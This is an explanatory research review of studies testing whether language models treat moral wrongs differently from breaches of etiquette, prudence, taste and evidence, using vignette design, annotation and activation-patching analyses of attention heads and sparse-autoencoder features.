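Liga and colleagues also searched the new pairs for features that respond differently to moral and other-norm pairs. Some features would do so even if morality were not special, because any two groups of phrases differ in topic and vocabulary. For comparison, they divided the four other norms into two groups of two in each of the three possible ways (for example, prudence and etiquette against aesthetics and evidence) and counted the features that separated those groups. They treated moral pairs as distinct only if more features separated them from other-norm pairs than separated the groups in any of these divisions.

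In one SAE for Llama-3.2-3B, about 52 features separated moral from other-norm pairs when the prompt ended in "morally", while no division among the other norms produced more than 21. Without that word, the moral division produced 25 and the largest division among the other norms produced 34, so the moral pairs no longer stood apart. Across all 14 SAEs, moral pairs stood apart in 12 with the word and in 3 without it, although two of the 12 detected almost no features and so provide little evidence.

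The researchers then replaced or moved the cue word. The middle column of the next table shows how active the word-detecting features were on moral pairs, relative to when the prompt ended in "morally". These figures are medians for the ten SAEs at the seventh layer or deeper.

| Wording | Activity of the word-detecting features | SAEs in which moral pairs stood apart |
|---|---|---|
| "… is morally" | 100% | 12 of 14 |
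| "… is ethically" | 79% | 7 of 14 |
| "… is socially" | 50% | 2 of 14 |
| "… is logically" | 31% | 0 of 14 |
| "Morally speaking, … is" | 18% | 9 of 14 |
| "… is" | 16% | 3 of 14 |

The two columns show different patterns. The word-detecting features respond to whichever word comes last, and most strongly to a moral one. They are hardly more active when the sentence starts with "Morally speaking" than when it has no cue word. Yet that wording made moral pairs stand apart in nine SAEs, which a detector of the last word cannot explain because the prompt ended in a bare "is". Naming the moral standard anywhere in the sentence seems to bring out a difference between moral and other-norm phrases in the hidden state.

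This could mean that a moral cue word draws out something specific to moral content, or just that it fits the moral phrases best. If it just fits best, a word that fits manners should have the same effect on etiquette. Adding "socially" did raise the verdict gap for etiquette pairs, from 0.77 to 1.64 times the gap for prudential, aesthetic and epistemic pairs (medians for seven models). Etiquette pairs also stood apart from those norms in 5 of the 14 SAEs with "socially", but in none with "morally", "logically" or no cue word.

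So a cue word that fits a kind of norm can set that kind apart. This probably explains part of the effect of "morally", though nobody can yet tell how much. "Socially" suited the moral pairs about as well as "morally" did, presumably because people also call cruelty socially unacceptable, so it could not serve as a purely non-moral comparison. "Logically" didn't help either, because it had failed to make the verdicts on the evidence pairs stand out. A better test would need a word that fits one non-moral standard and clearly doesn't fit moral wrongs. "Strategically" might work for prudence.

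### A small effect that remains without the word

The features that separate moral from other-norm pairs also have a small effect on verdicts. Liga and colleagues chose the features on half of the pairs and removed them while the model judged the other half, then swapped the halves. Without the cue word, removing the features lowered the moral verdict gap by 5 to 10% in 4 of the 10 SAEs tested, lowered the other-norm gap by at most 0.02 and had no effect on the descriptive pairs. The clearest case was the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, where the moral gap fell by 0.054 and the other-norm gap did not change. With the cue word, only 2 of the 10 SAEs showed a similar effect.

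The effect appears without the cue word, so the cue word cannot have created it. But all four SAEs belong to small models, and the one for Llama-3.1-8B showed no such effect. Some of the features respond to words such as "stealing", "torture" and "fraud", a few to abstract ideas such as injustice, and many to punctuation and common function words. The effect might therefore come from emotionally loaded words in the phrases, which would make it another effect of wording.

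### Loaded words and buried details

Most vignettes in moral psychology contain vocabulary of this kind. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) describe how a vignette's writer "pre-highlights" the moral features of a case. The writer leaves out irrelevant details such as the weather, chooses verbs such as "steal", "lie" or "save", and presents the case as an explicit dilemma. Readers also assume that whatever a short story mentions must matter. The writer has therefore identified much of what makes the case a moral problem before a model sees it.

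To find out how much this helps, the researchers ran two experiments with six models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In each, the models and members of the public analysed 12 cases. They had to identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what other information would help. Nearly 600 other people then compared pairs of answers without being asked to agree with the verdicts.

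The first experiment used published vignettes, such as one about a doctor with enough medicine for only one of two patients. Four of the six models did significantly better than people at identifying the morally relevant features, and no model did significantly worse on any of the five tasks. The second experiment used new cases from an unpublished collection, and the researchers removed morally loaded language and included irrelevant details. Three models did significantly worse than people at identifying the morally relevant features, and the other three did about as well as people. The largest change was in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose estimated scores imply that its answer would beat the human one in about 53% of comparisons in the first experiment and 41% in the second. No model differed significantly from people in the second experiment at explaining why the features mattered or at reaching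 a conclusion.

The reversal fits the idea that pre-highlighting helps models, but the two experiments differed in several other ways. The published vignettes may have been in the training data, different people wrote the human answers, and most of the judges lived in North America in the first experiment and in Britain in the second. The second experiment also removed loaded words and added irrelevant details at the same time, so the comparison cannot show which change mattered more. The human answers were the best of several for each case, which makes them a high standard.

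Seth Lazar, one of the same authors, later co-wrote what seems to be a reply. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that pessimistic studies have underestimated models. They reanalysed MoReBench, a benchmark that scores models' analyses of dilemmas against lists of considerations written by philosophers. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 68 to 72% when they wrote an ordinary analysis. When Zhu and Lazar asked them to list considerations instead, as the philosophers had, the models' lists covered 84 to 89% of the philosophers' points. Many of the philosophers' criteria were also too specific by the benchmark's own rules. After Zhu and Lazar rewrote 44% of them, the average score of 13 models rose from 71 to 89%.

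This is good evidence that the models can identify which considerations bear on a clearly presented dilemma, and that the wording of a scoring rule can make them look worse than they are. It doesn't answer Kilov and colleagues, because the MoReBench cases are structured dilemmas in which the author has already selected what matters. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that a model could do well on their task and still fail in messier settings where it has to pick out what matters itself. It therefore remains unclear whether newer models do better with buried details.

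Loaded words could easily create an apparent difference between moral and conventional judgment. In "she steals a classmate's pencil", the verb already implies wrongdoing, whereas "he wears pyjamas to school" only describes what the boy does. A model that reacted to the verb would condemn the theft more strongly even if it drew no distinction between moral and conventional wrongs. A fairer wording would be "she puts a classmate's pencil in her bag and takes it home without asking". Researchers can also write pairs in which the better and worse acts differ only by a neutral word, such as "with" or "without". Liga and colleagues did this in 73 additional pairs that they used to study neurons.

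Emotional details pose a similar problem. Zhu and Lazar cite work by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. Moral vignettes contain more tears and injuries than vignettes about table manners, so some of the extra condemnation could come from the emotional detail.

Buried details would probably have the opposite effect. In a long, untidy story, a model may miss that a remark humiliated somebody but detect that a guest wore shorts to a wedding. It would then rate the remark as less wrong than it should, and a real difference between its moral and conventional judgments might not show up in the results.

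### The vocabulary of the setting

The words that come with a story's setting may also affect a model's judgment, even when none of them are loaded. Dasdan and colleagues describe a possible vocabulary trap, in which an incidental word, such as the name of the device that diverts a trolley, activates patterns that alter the verdict or the reasons for it, although nothing morally relevant has changed.

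Their observations make the idea worth testing but don't confirm it. They compared trolley problems that varied the device, from a lever to a laser sensor to a military order, with others that kept the lever and varied the people on the tracks. Changing the device rearranged the eight most active neurons somewhat more than changing the people did. But a neuron that responds to the word "laser" will be more active when the prompt mentions a laser, whether or not that neuron affects the verdict. The researchers also suggest that knowledge about the setting may be a proper part of judging the case, that the model may only be comparing five deaths with one, or that it may have learned to be cautious about choosing between named groups.

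Dasdan and colleagues also noticed that moral vocabulary did not reliably put ethics-related neurons among the most active. In the 31 trolley prompts, the first neuron whose description mentioned ethics typically ranked third by activity. When the prompt asked the model to rank Haidt's moral foundations, a request full of moral terms, the first such neuron ranked 78th. They conjecture that concrete harm to identifiable people matters more than moral words. The neuron rankings are compatible with the SAE results because they used each neuron's strongest activity anywhere in the prompt or the response, while the SAE results came from the hidden state at the last word. The rankings are also fragile, because an automated system wrote the neuron descriptions and relabelling a single neuron changes the typical rank.

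If a model's judgments depend on the vocabulary of the prompt, it could appear to distinguish moral from conventional norms when the moral cases take place in hospitals and the conventional ones at dinner parties. Researchers can prevent this by putting both kinds of act in the same setting. For example, one guest at a dinner party might insult the host's daughter, and another might start eating before everyone has sat down.

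### Option labels

Many studies ask a model to choose between two options. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that the labels on those options can produce what looks like a moral preference. They repeated a study by Kazuhiro Takemoto based on the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. Takemoto had labelled the two outcomes "Case 1" and "Case 2". When Oh and Demberg kept the scenarios but changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all of LLaMa2-7B-chat's apparent preferences reversed, and the model almost always chose (B) or refused to choose.

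A model that always chooses (B) should show no preference between young and old people if each group is equally likely to benefit from (B). But in Takemoto's scenarios, "Case 1" favoured the old over the young about three times as often as it favoured the young over the old. The contrasts between pets and humans, between men and women, and several others were similarly unbalanced. A preference for a label therefore looked like a preference for a group. After Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios, two versions of the open model OLMo showed almost no preference on many of the contrasts.

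Balancing removed this bias but not the instability. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the most consistent of the four models they tested for this, gave the same answer to all 16 versions of a prompt in only 12.6% of cases. It was more consistent when the choice was easier. Changes in wording and labels altered its answer in 16% of cases when the only difference between the options was humans versus pets, but in 70% when it was men versus women. The researchers also report that models were highly accurate across prompts when one of the options killed nobody.

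A model's preference for one answer label could look like a moral/conventional difference if the labels are unbalanced. Suppose a model always answers "A" when a researcher asks which of two acts is worse. If the wrong act is option A in 75% of the moral questions and 25% of the conventional ones, the model will seem three times as good at recognising moral wrongs as conventional ones. If the wrong act is option A in half of each set, the model will be right half the time on both, so its bias can't create a difference, though it could still hide a real one.

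The best remedy is to present every question in both orders. Liga and colleagues did this in an additional test, where models chose between the better and worse versions of each pair, labelled "A" and "B". They measured how strongly a model favoured "A" over "B" when the better version was A, then subtracted the same measure for the reverse order. The subtraction removes any constant preference for "A", which raises both numbers equally. By this measure, the typical model preferred the better version in 90% of pairs, so these models respond to content when they choose between labelled options.

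### Small edits and changes of perspective

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) that trivial changes to a story affect models' verdicts much less than these results might suggest. They took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged who was at fault in each post and in edited versions of it.

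| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Removing a sentence, or adding or altering an irrelevant detail | 7.5% |
| Adding a cue that favours or blames the narrator | 10.8% |
| Rewriting the post in neutral first-person or third-person form | 24.3% |

The models changed 4 to 13% of their verdicts when they judged the same unedited post again. The 7.5% for irrelevant details is within that range, and those changes went about equally in both directions. Edits like these mostly add noise, which a researcher can reduce by using more cases. In a version of Turiel's authority test, an irrelevant announcement in the comparison prompt should therefore have little systematic effect.

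Persuasive cues moved verdicts in a particular direction. Mentioning that other people blamed the narrator raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. When narrators defended themselves, the models tended to blame them more. In one post, a man wonders whether he was wrong to question his anxious girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him. If the wrongdoers in a set of moral vignettes defend themselves while the rude guests in a set of etiquette vignettes apologise, the model may be responding to their attitudes rather than to the kind of norm they broke.

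Changing the perspective had a larger effect. Rewriting a post in the third person changed 27% of verdicts, and verdicts generally shifted from blaming one party towards blaming everyone or no one. The rewriting also removed the forum's slang and its familiar closing question, so perspective may not be the only cause. A researcher who took moral cases from third-person vignettes and etiquette cases from first-person posts could mistake this shift for a difference between moral and conventional judgment.

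The instructions mattered at least as much. On 100 unedited posts, asking for an explanation before the verdict changed 23% of verdicts, and so did moving the same instructions into the system prompt, the part of the input where developers set general rules. Without an instruction to judge, the models often gave supportive advice instead, and in a larger sample that included edited posts, the share of verdicts blaming only the narrator fell from 38% to 9%. Comparing a model's score on a benchmark of moral dilemmas with its score on a benchmark of social norms is therefore risky, because the two probably ask for verdicts in different ways.

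Using the same format for all cases solves that problem but may not remove every effect of the format. Including "morally" in every prompt, for example, affected some kinds of pair more than others. Even random noise can have unequal effects. In the Reddit posts, verdicts that nobody was at fault changed in 54% of the edited versions, compared with 9% for verdicts that blamed only the other party. Suppose a model condemns 100 cruel acts and 100 rude ones, and small edits then reverse 5 of the verdicts on cruelty and 30 of those on rudeness. The model will appear to take cruelty more seriously, even if the rudeness verdicts changed more often only because more of those cases were borderline. Asking about each unedited case several times would show which verdicts were unstable from the start.

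## What if it is unclear which norm applies, or what is right?

A case of rudeness is borderline when people disagree about whether a guest did anything wrong. Two other kinds of ambiguity can distort a comparison between moral and other judgments. First, people may agree that an act is wrong but not about which standard it breaks. Coming to a dinner party with a bad cold, for example, puts other people at risk and is also bad manners. Second, the question itself may be ambiguous, because words such as "wrong", "bad" and "should" can express any standard. "You should have called the restaurant" might mean that the staff kept a table free for nothing, or that you would have got a better table.

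### When people disagree about the verdict

A model could judge a moral case differently from an etiquette case simply because one is clear and the other debatable. Nearly everyone condemns reading a friend's diary, for example, while only some people mind jeans at the opera. A model trained on human writing will probably condemn reading the diary more firmly, and this will look like a difference between morality and etiquette. But if the comparison is between helping a dying parent to end their life and spitting at the dinner table, the model may condemn the spitting more firmly.

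Matching the acts for average seriousness doesn't solve this. If half the raters give assisted suicide 8 out of 9 and the other half give it 0, the average is 4, the same as for a rude remark that everybody rates 4. The researcher also has to match the acts for how much raters disagree.

Moral cases can be less clear than prudential ones. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators read 100 dilemmas. They agreed almost perfectly on what was best for the person described (an agreement score of 0.92), but much less on which decision was preferable (0.32 to 0.36). Some moral disagreement is expected in dilemmas, but anyone who took both kinds of judgment from this set would be comparing debatable moral verdicts with clear prudential ones.

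*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested 28 models on 687 clear moral scenarios and 680 ambiguous ones, each with a choice of two actions. The scenarios drew on ten rules of common morality proposed by the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". In one clear scenario, a driver can wait for a pedestrian or accelerate and hit them. In one ambiguous scenario, a terminally ill mother asks for help to end her life. GPT-4 drafted the clear scenarios, and three annotators voted on whether one action was clearly preferable. The researchers wrote 100 of the ambiguous scenarios by hand, used an older OpenAI model to generate more, and removed duplicates and incoherent cases themselves.

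They asked each question in six forms, using three wordings with the actions in both orders, and sampled several answers to each form. They then measured the model's uncertainty by its entropy:

uncertainty = −(p × log₂ p + q × log₂ q)

Here p and q are the probabilities that the model chooses each action. The result is 1 if it chooses each action half of the time, about 0.7 if it chooses one action 80% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one.

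An even split may mean that the model is undecided, or that it always picks the first option. To tell these apart, the researchers also measured the uncertainty within each form and how similar the answers were across forms.

In the clear scenarios, most models chose the action that the annotators preferred. The exceptions, where models chose differently even though the right action was clear to people, mostly involved cheating in sports and games. Shi and Scherrer (2024), in *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios*, report that 11 of the 28 models chose to fake a foul in basketball, and suggest that the training text contained many examples of people doing so.

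In the ambiguous scenarios, most models were uncertain, but seven, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, had an average uncertainty of 0.7. Four of the commercial models also agreed closely with one another. For example, all four strongly preferred to refuse the dying mother's request. Scherrer and colleagues suspected that training on human preferences had given these models firm opinions that carried over to ambiguous cases.

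Those models are long out of date, and newer ones usually have firm opinions. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* applied the same measure to 22 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 302 of the ambiguous scenarios. For 19 of the models, the median probability of choosing the action that broke the rule was below one half, and at most companies the newer models kept to the rules more firmly than the older ones. The researchers also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the scenarios and sorted these by whether people favoured keeping the rule, favoured breaking it or were divided. The best-aligned models from six developers matched people's category in only 35 to 65% of cases.

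Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, found something similar with 1,618 real dilemmas from a Reddit forum. They asked each model for as many verdicts as people had given, then compared the shares of verdicts that called the behaviour acceptable. The shares were close when people agreed. When people were evenly divided, the shares from GPT models differed from people's by 34 percentage points on average. Even the best models often gave the same verdict almost every time, usually "acceptable". *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that people often declined to choose between two patients when the considerations were closely balanced, but models rarely did, even when given an explicit option to be undecided.

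A model's firm verdict is therefore poor evidence that a case is clear, and researchers should judge clarity by people's answers. Whether the model is undecided still matters, because its answer may then be easier to change. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short irrelevant stories, such as one about a pleasant picnic, before the scenarios from the 2023 survey. In the ambiguous scenarios, the stories changed the probability that a model chose a given action by 10 to 21 percentage points on average. The changes were smaller in the clear scenarios for three of the four models.

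In a test of authority independence, a head teacher's permission might change a model's verdicts on debatable etiquette cases more than its verdicts on clear moral wrongs, even if the model gave authority the same weight in both.

### When people agree on the verdict but not on the standard

Shoplifting is unfair to the shopkeeper, and it is also imprudent because the thief may be arrested. If most of the moral violations in a test are also imprudent, a model may condemn them more strongly only because they violate two norms. If the breaches of etiquette also hurt somebody's feelings, they are partly moral violations, and a real difference between the two groups will look smaller than it is.

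Liga and colleagues dealt with this by having five annotators rate 242 minimal pairs. Claude had drafted the pairs to fit particular standards, but the researchers treated these intended standards as guesses, and the annotators did not know them. For each pair, the annotators chose the better version, rated how much worse the other was, and decided whether the pair involved a judgment of anyone's action, choice or work. If it did, they rated from 0 to 3 how much the difference was a matter of each of the five standards. Because they rated the standards separately, they could mark a pair as both moral and prudential.

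The researchers kept a pair if it met these conditions:

- At least four annotators chose the intended version as better.
- At least four put the pair in the intended class, which was moral, another norm or no norm. An equal top rating for the moral standard and another one counted for neither class.
- The median moral rating was at least 2 for a moral pair and at most 1 for any other.
- No more than two annotators marked the pair as unclear, and all five answered the deciding questions.

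The annotators agreed almost perfectly on which version was better. Their agreement score was 0.738 on which standard applied and 0.851 on the three broader classes. The researchers kept 227 pairs, including all 40 descriptive ones. The table shows the rest.

| Intended standard | Pairs rated | Pairs kept | Average moral rating of kept pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | 89 | 80 | 2.8 |
| Prudential | 41 | 37 | 0.1 |
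| Etiquette | 24 | 22 | 0.3 |
| Aesthetic | 24 | 24 | 0.0 |
| Epistemic | 24 | 24 | 0.5 |

All 15 dropped pairs, nine moral and six from other norms, failed because too few annotators identified the intended class, typically because a second standard seemed as relevant as the intended one. None failed because people disagreed about which version was better. Some verdicts could still be debatable, since everyone may think it better to greet the host than to avoid them, yet disagree about whether avoiding the host is wrong.

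The rule separates moral pairs from the rest more reliably than it separates the other norms from each other. An etiquette pair could stay even if most annotators thought it was about taste. Only 15 of the 37 prudential pairs had at least four annotators who rated prudence highest and gave it at least 2. Many of the other prudential pairs described choosing something based on information, which the annotators also saw as a matter of evidence. Comparisons between morality and prudence therefore rest on fewer clear cases than the table suggests.

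The annotators' agreement shows that ordinary readers see the contrast the researchers built into the pairs. As Liga and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the contrast fits a classification derived from theory. The instructions also contributed to the agreement, because they defined the moral standard by effects on other people and told annotators to decide between moral and prudential by asking whose interests were at stake. An annotator who thought that eating a dead pet was immoral but harmed nobody would have had no label that clearly fit. Five annotators also cannot represent everyone, particularly where cultures differ in their beliefs about who is harmed.

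The models' mistakes in naming the standard suggest that the boundaries between standards are not sharp, even among the pairs that were kept. The models sometimes took epistemic pairs for moral ones, and the annotators also rated the epistemic pairs as the most moral of the non-moral pairs. The annotators saw little overlap between the other standards that the models confused, and the label words may partly explain those mistakes. The label for prudence was "safety", but endangering someone else is a moral matter. The label for aesthetics was "taste", but a rude joke is also in bad taste.

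### When one word can express several standards

The wording of a question about conduct can cause the same trouble. Suppose a model says that forgetting the tent was not wrong, but that the camper should have packed it. The model would then seem to treat prudence differently from morality when the question uses "wrong", but to treat the two alike when it uses "should". The model may just take "wrong" to mean "morally wrong", as people often do. The difference would then come from how it understands the word, and it could still judge the camper and the cruel child in the same way.

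Ambiguous words can also hide a difference. The score used by Liga and colleagues counts all negative answer words alike. If a model gave "immoral" a probability of 0.4 after the phrase about mocking the child, and gave "foolish" the same probability after the phrase about the tent, each word would add the same amount to its phrase's score, even though the words express different standards. Reporting each word separately would show whether the model chooses different words for the two acts.

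"Must" is ambiguous too. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) studies how such words affect models' normative judgments in both clear and ambiguous scenarios. In one scenario, a car mechanic repairs a customer's car and makes sure it is safe to drive. A second version says the mechanic "must" do this, and a third uses "encourage" instead. The "must" could refer to a moral duty, a contract or what it takes to stay in business, so if adding it made a model more likely to see an obligation, that obligation would not have to be a moral one.

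A researcher can ask about each act several times, naming a different standard each time, such as how immoral, how rude or how unwise it was. A model that separates the standards should rate mocking a child as very immoral but not especially unwise, and forgetting the tent as very unwise but not especially immoral. Even then, a model may not apply only the named standard. Cho and colleagues labelled the ends of their grammar scale "ungrammatical" and "perfectly grammatical", and several models still gave lower ratings to grammatical sentences about terrible acts.

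### Acts that break several norms at once

Clear cases are the right place to start, because a model that treats even plain cruelty and plain imprudence alike is unlikely to show a distinction in messier ones. But everyday conduct is often messy. Only 15 of the 242 pairs failed the test, which is little evidence of how common mixed cases are, because each pair was meant to fit one standard. Going by people's ratings, at least 51% of the scenarios that Rai and colleagues took from the Social Chemistry collection were both socially inappropriate and morally wrong.

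A model could distinguish the standards when only one applies but fail to distinguish them when several do. For example, its verdict might depend only on the most serious fault.

One way to find out is to combine two clear cases into a mixed one. Three friends leave a restaurant early. The first pays her share but doesn't say goodbye, which is only rude. The second says goodbye but doesn't pay his share, which is mainly unfair to the others. The third does neither. The researcher then adds that the group had agreed beforehand that nobody needed to say goodbye.

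A model that distinguishes the two faults should now stop objecting to the first friend, still object to the second, and object to the third about as much as to the second. A researcher who asked only whether each act was still wrong would see no sign that the original objection to the third friend's exit depended partly on the group's rules.

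## Do models use the same internal parts for moral and other judgments?

A model may judge both that people shouldn't leave a restaurant without paying and that they shouldn't leave without saying goodbye. Its answers cannot show whether the same internal parts produce both verdicts. To find out, Liga and colleagues located the attention heads that most affect moral verdicts in each of 14 models, then measured how much those heads affect verdicts about manners, prudence, taste and evidence.

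### Copying one head's output

Their main method was activation patching, which means replacing part of a model's internal activity on one prompt with its activity on another. For the pair about the crying child, it works like this:

1. Run the model on the phrase about comforting the child and save the output of every attention head.
2. Run the model on the phrase about mocking the child and record its score (positive minus negative answer words).
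3. Run the phrase about mocking again, but replace one head's output with the output saved in step 1. Let the rest of the model run normally.
4. Record how far the score has moved.
5. Repeat this for every other head, one at a time.

effect of a head = score of the worse version with that head's output copied in − ordinary score of the worse version

Suppose mocking normally scores −0.45 and comforting scores 0.40. If copying one head's output raises the score for mocking to −0.41, that head's effect is 0.04, or about 5% of the difference between the two original scores.

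Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain why copying a head's output is more precise than switching the head off. A model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Switching off a head could spoil this answer by disturbing anything the model needs, including the information that the text is in English. Copying the head's output from "The Louvre is in" changes only what differs between the two prompts, so a shift towards "Paris" suggests that the head carries information about the landmark. Similarly, copying the output of a head that responds only to the playground should have almost no effect on the pair about the child, because both versions mention the playground.

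The direction of copying also affects which heads the test can find. Suppose either of two heads is enough for a favourable verdict. Copying the better version's output into either head will then improve the verdict on the worse version. But copying the worse version's output into one head while the model processes the better version may change nothing, because the other head is still enough. If a favourable verdict requires both heads, only copying from the worse version into the better one will reveal them one at a time. Liga and colleagues mainly copied from the better version into the worse one, and repeated the test in the other direction as a check.

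### A head's share of the effect

Some pairs produce larger effects than others in nearly every head. To compare heads fairly, Liga and colleagues converted each effect into a share, ignoring whether it raised or lowered the score:

share of a head = size of its effect ÷ sum of the sizes of all heads' effects on the same pair

Here is an invented model with only four heads.

| Head | Effect on a moral pair | Share | Effect on an other-norm pair | Share |
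|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08 | 40% | 0.04 | 40% |
| B | 0.04 | 20% | 0.02 | 20% |
| C | 0.06 | 30% | 0.02 | 20% |
| D | 0.02 | 10% | 0.02 | 20% |
| Total | 0.20 | 100% | 0.10 | 100% |

Heads A and B have twice as much effect on the moral pair as on the other pair, but so do all four heads combined. A and B jointly account for 60% of the total effect on both pairs, a ratio of 1, so nothing suggests that they specialise in morality. Head C accounts for 30% of the total on the moral pair and 20% on the other. If that ratio of 1.5 held across many pairs, head C would contribute relatively more to moral judgments than to others.

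The researchers averaged the shares over all pairs of each kind before dividing. The shares are useful for comparing heads, but removing a head with a 40% share would not necessarily remove 40% of the verdict, because the effects of separate heads may not add up.

### Three ways to mistake a general head for a moral one

Raw effects are misleading when one set of prompts affects the whole model more strongly. Liga and colleagues first used their old moral pairs and descriptive controls to search for heads specialised in morality. In each base model, between 86% and 100% of the heads had a larger average effect on the moral pairs. It is unlikely that almost every head specialises in morality, and comparing each head's share of the effect showed that much of the difference was common to all heads. Even so, in 11 of the 14 models, the head that stood out most in the raw comparison had a share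 1.9 to 6.7 times as large on moral pairs as on descriptive ones. Without further tests, this could easily have been mistaken for the discovery of a moral head.

However, the descriptive controls also differed from the moral items in their endings and answer words, so a head that responds to the word "morally", or helps the model choose between "right" and "wrong", would appear specific to moral judgment in this comparison. In the pilot study, the overall difference in raw effects nearly disappeared when the controls were pairs about other norms.

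The third mistake is to test heads on the same pairs used to select them, where they stand out partly by luck. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this circular analysis, or "double dipping". In the pilot, the share of Llama-3.2-1B's top head was 2.43 times as large on the moral pairs used to select it as on other-norm pairs with the same ending. On the new pairs, the average ratio for the top heads of all 14 models was 1.12 with "morally" and 0.95 without it. Luck may not explain the whole drop, because the new pairs also matched each other better.

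Testing on new pairs removes the role of luck in choosing the heads, but another bias remains. The effect is spread across the heads somewhat differently for any two groups of phrases, so heads that matter most for one set of moral pairs will tend to matter for other moral pairs too. Similarly, heads chosen for their effect on verdicts about hedges and murals would probably affect other aesthetic pairs more than moral ones.

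To measure this bias, the researchers chose ten heads on a random half of the new moral pairs and calculated how much these heads favoured the remaining moral pairs over other-norm pairs. Then they did the reverse, choosing ten heads on half of the other-norm pairs and calculating how much those heads favoured other-norm pairs. If each set favours the kind of pair it was chosen on by 20%, the first result gives no reason to think that morality is special.

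| Prompt | Heads chosen on moral pairs: moral share ÷ other-norm share | Heads chosen on other-norm pairs: other-norm share ÷ moral share |
|---|---|---|
| Two opening sentences, then "… is morally" | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| Two opening sentences, then "… is" | 0.99 | 1.12 |
| "… is morally" with no opening sentences | 1.18 | 0.93 |

The moral selection has an advantage only with the last prompt, and without the cue word the other selection has the advantage. Searching directly for heads with a larger moral than other-norm share did no better. On new pairs, the heads it found favoured moral pairs by factors of 1.1 to 1.7, depending on the model and prompt, but heads chosen to separate two non-moral norms from the other two reached factors of 0.9 to 1.7. No model's moral heads clearly exceeded these comparisons.

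### Nearly equal shares

For the main test, Liga and colleagues took the ten heads in each model that had looked most moral in the first search and measured their shares on the new pairs. The average ratio of moral to other-norm shares was 1.00 (confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) with "morally" in the prompt and 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96) without it. Both intervals lie inside the researchers' margin of 0.8 to 1.25, so by their rules there was no meaningful difference.

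This is strong evidence against the moral-content reading of these heads. The cue-word reading also fits poorly, because the heads still contributed four to five times as much as ten random heads when the prompt did not contain "morally". The general-norm reading fits best, since the heads contributed about as much to verdicts on forgetting a tent or slighting a host as to verdicts on cruelty.

The second interval lies below 1, which might suggest that the heads matter slightly less for moral verdicts when the cue word is absent, but this small difference depends on the method. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different ways of patching a model and scoring its output can lead to different conclusions. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer scores based on logarithms, because the same contribution from a head can raise a probability by 1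 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. When Liga and colleagues used such a score, the ratio without the cue word was 0.98. When they copied from the worse version into the better one, it was 1.03.

Other comparisons also stayed close to 1.

| Comparison | Ratio with "morally" | Ratio without it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral and prudential pairs | 1.05 | 0.94 |
| Moral and etiquette pairs | 0.95 | 0.94 |
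| Moral and aesthetic pairs | 1.09 | 0.91 |
| Moral and epistemic pairs | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Pairs that people rated as equally serious | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Pairs with similar verdict gaps in the model | 0.97 | 0.88 |

The etiquette row comes closest to Turiel's contrast between morality and convention, but it is based on only 18 etiquette pairs. The last two rows make it unlikely that a difference in seriousness hid a moral preference.

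Individual models varied around the average. With the cue word "morally" in the prompt, the ratio ranged from 0.83 in Llama-3.1-8B to 1.22 in Qwen2.5-14B. Individual models' confidence intervals lay wholly inside the margin in 8 of 14 cases with the cue word and 5 of 14 without it. None lay wholly above the margin. So the evidence that the heads treat moral and other norms alike is good for these models as a group but inconclusive for several of them individually. Qwen2.5-14B looks most like an exception, but its ratio fell to 0.91 without the cue word.

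The heads do receive information about which standard applies. A simple classifier identified the intended standard from their combined output on prompts without a cue word, with a typical accuracy of 83%, compared with 20% for guessing. It did equally well with ten random heads, so this information seems to be widespread in the model. But it doesn't change how much of the effect the ten heads account for.

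The researchers also measured which words the heads attended to. When the prompt ended in "is morally", the heads gave those two words 28% of their attention, compared with 15% for the average head, and they paid more attention than average to the words that distinguish the two versions. They did this equally for moral and other-norm pairs. In 13 of the 14 models, the difference between the two versions reached the last word of the prompt at the same layer, or within one layer, for both kinds of pair. Adding "morally" delayed its arrival from about halfway through the model to about two thirds of the way through. This test would not detect a separate moral process that ran in the same layers.

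### What happens without these heads

Copying shows that a head can shift a verdict, but the model might not need it. Liga and colleagues therefore replaced the output of all ten heads with its average over many prompts, which removed its information about the particular phrase. The next table shows how much the verdict gap typically fell.

| Prompt | Moral pairs | Other-norm pairs |
|---|---|---|
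| With "morally" | 23% | 28% |
| Without "morally" | 18% | 21% |

Removing ten random heads lowered the gap by only about 1%. In 10 of the 14 models, removing the chosen heads had a larger effect than removing any of 20 random sets. If the chosen heads were specific to moral judgment, removing them should have weakened the verdict on mocking the child and left the verdict on forgetting the tent mostly intact. Instead, verdicts on other norms typically weakened slightly more than moral verdicts.

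The result doesn't depend on the word "morally" or on the two opening sentences. When the prompt was just the phrase followed by "is", removing the heads lowered the gap by 24% for moral pairs and 22% for other-norm pairs. When the prompt was a plain question about whether the phrase was good or bad, the reductions were 30% and 35%.

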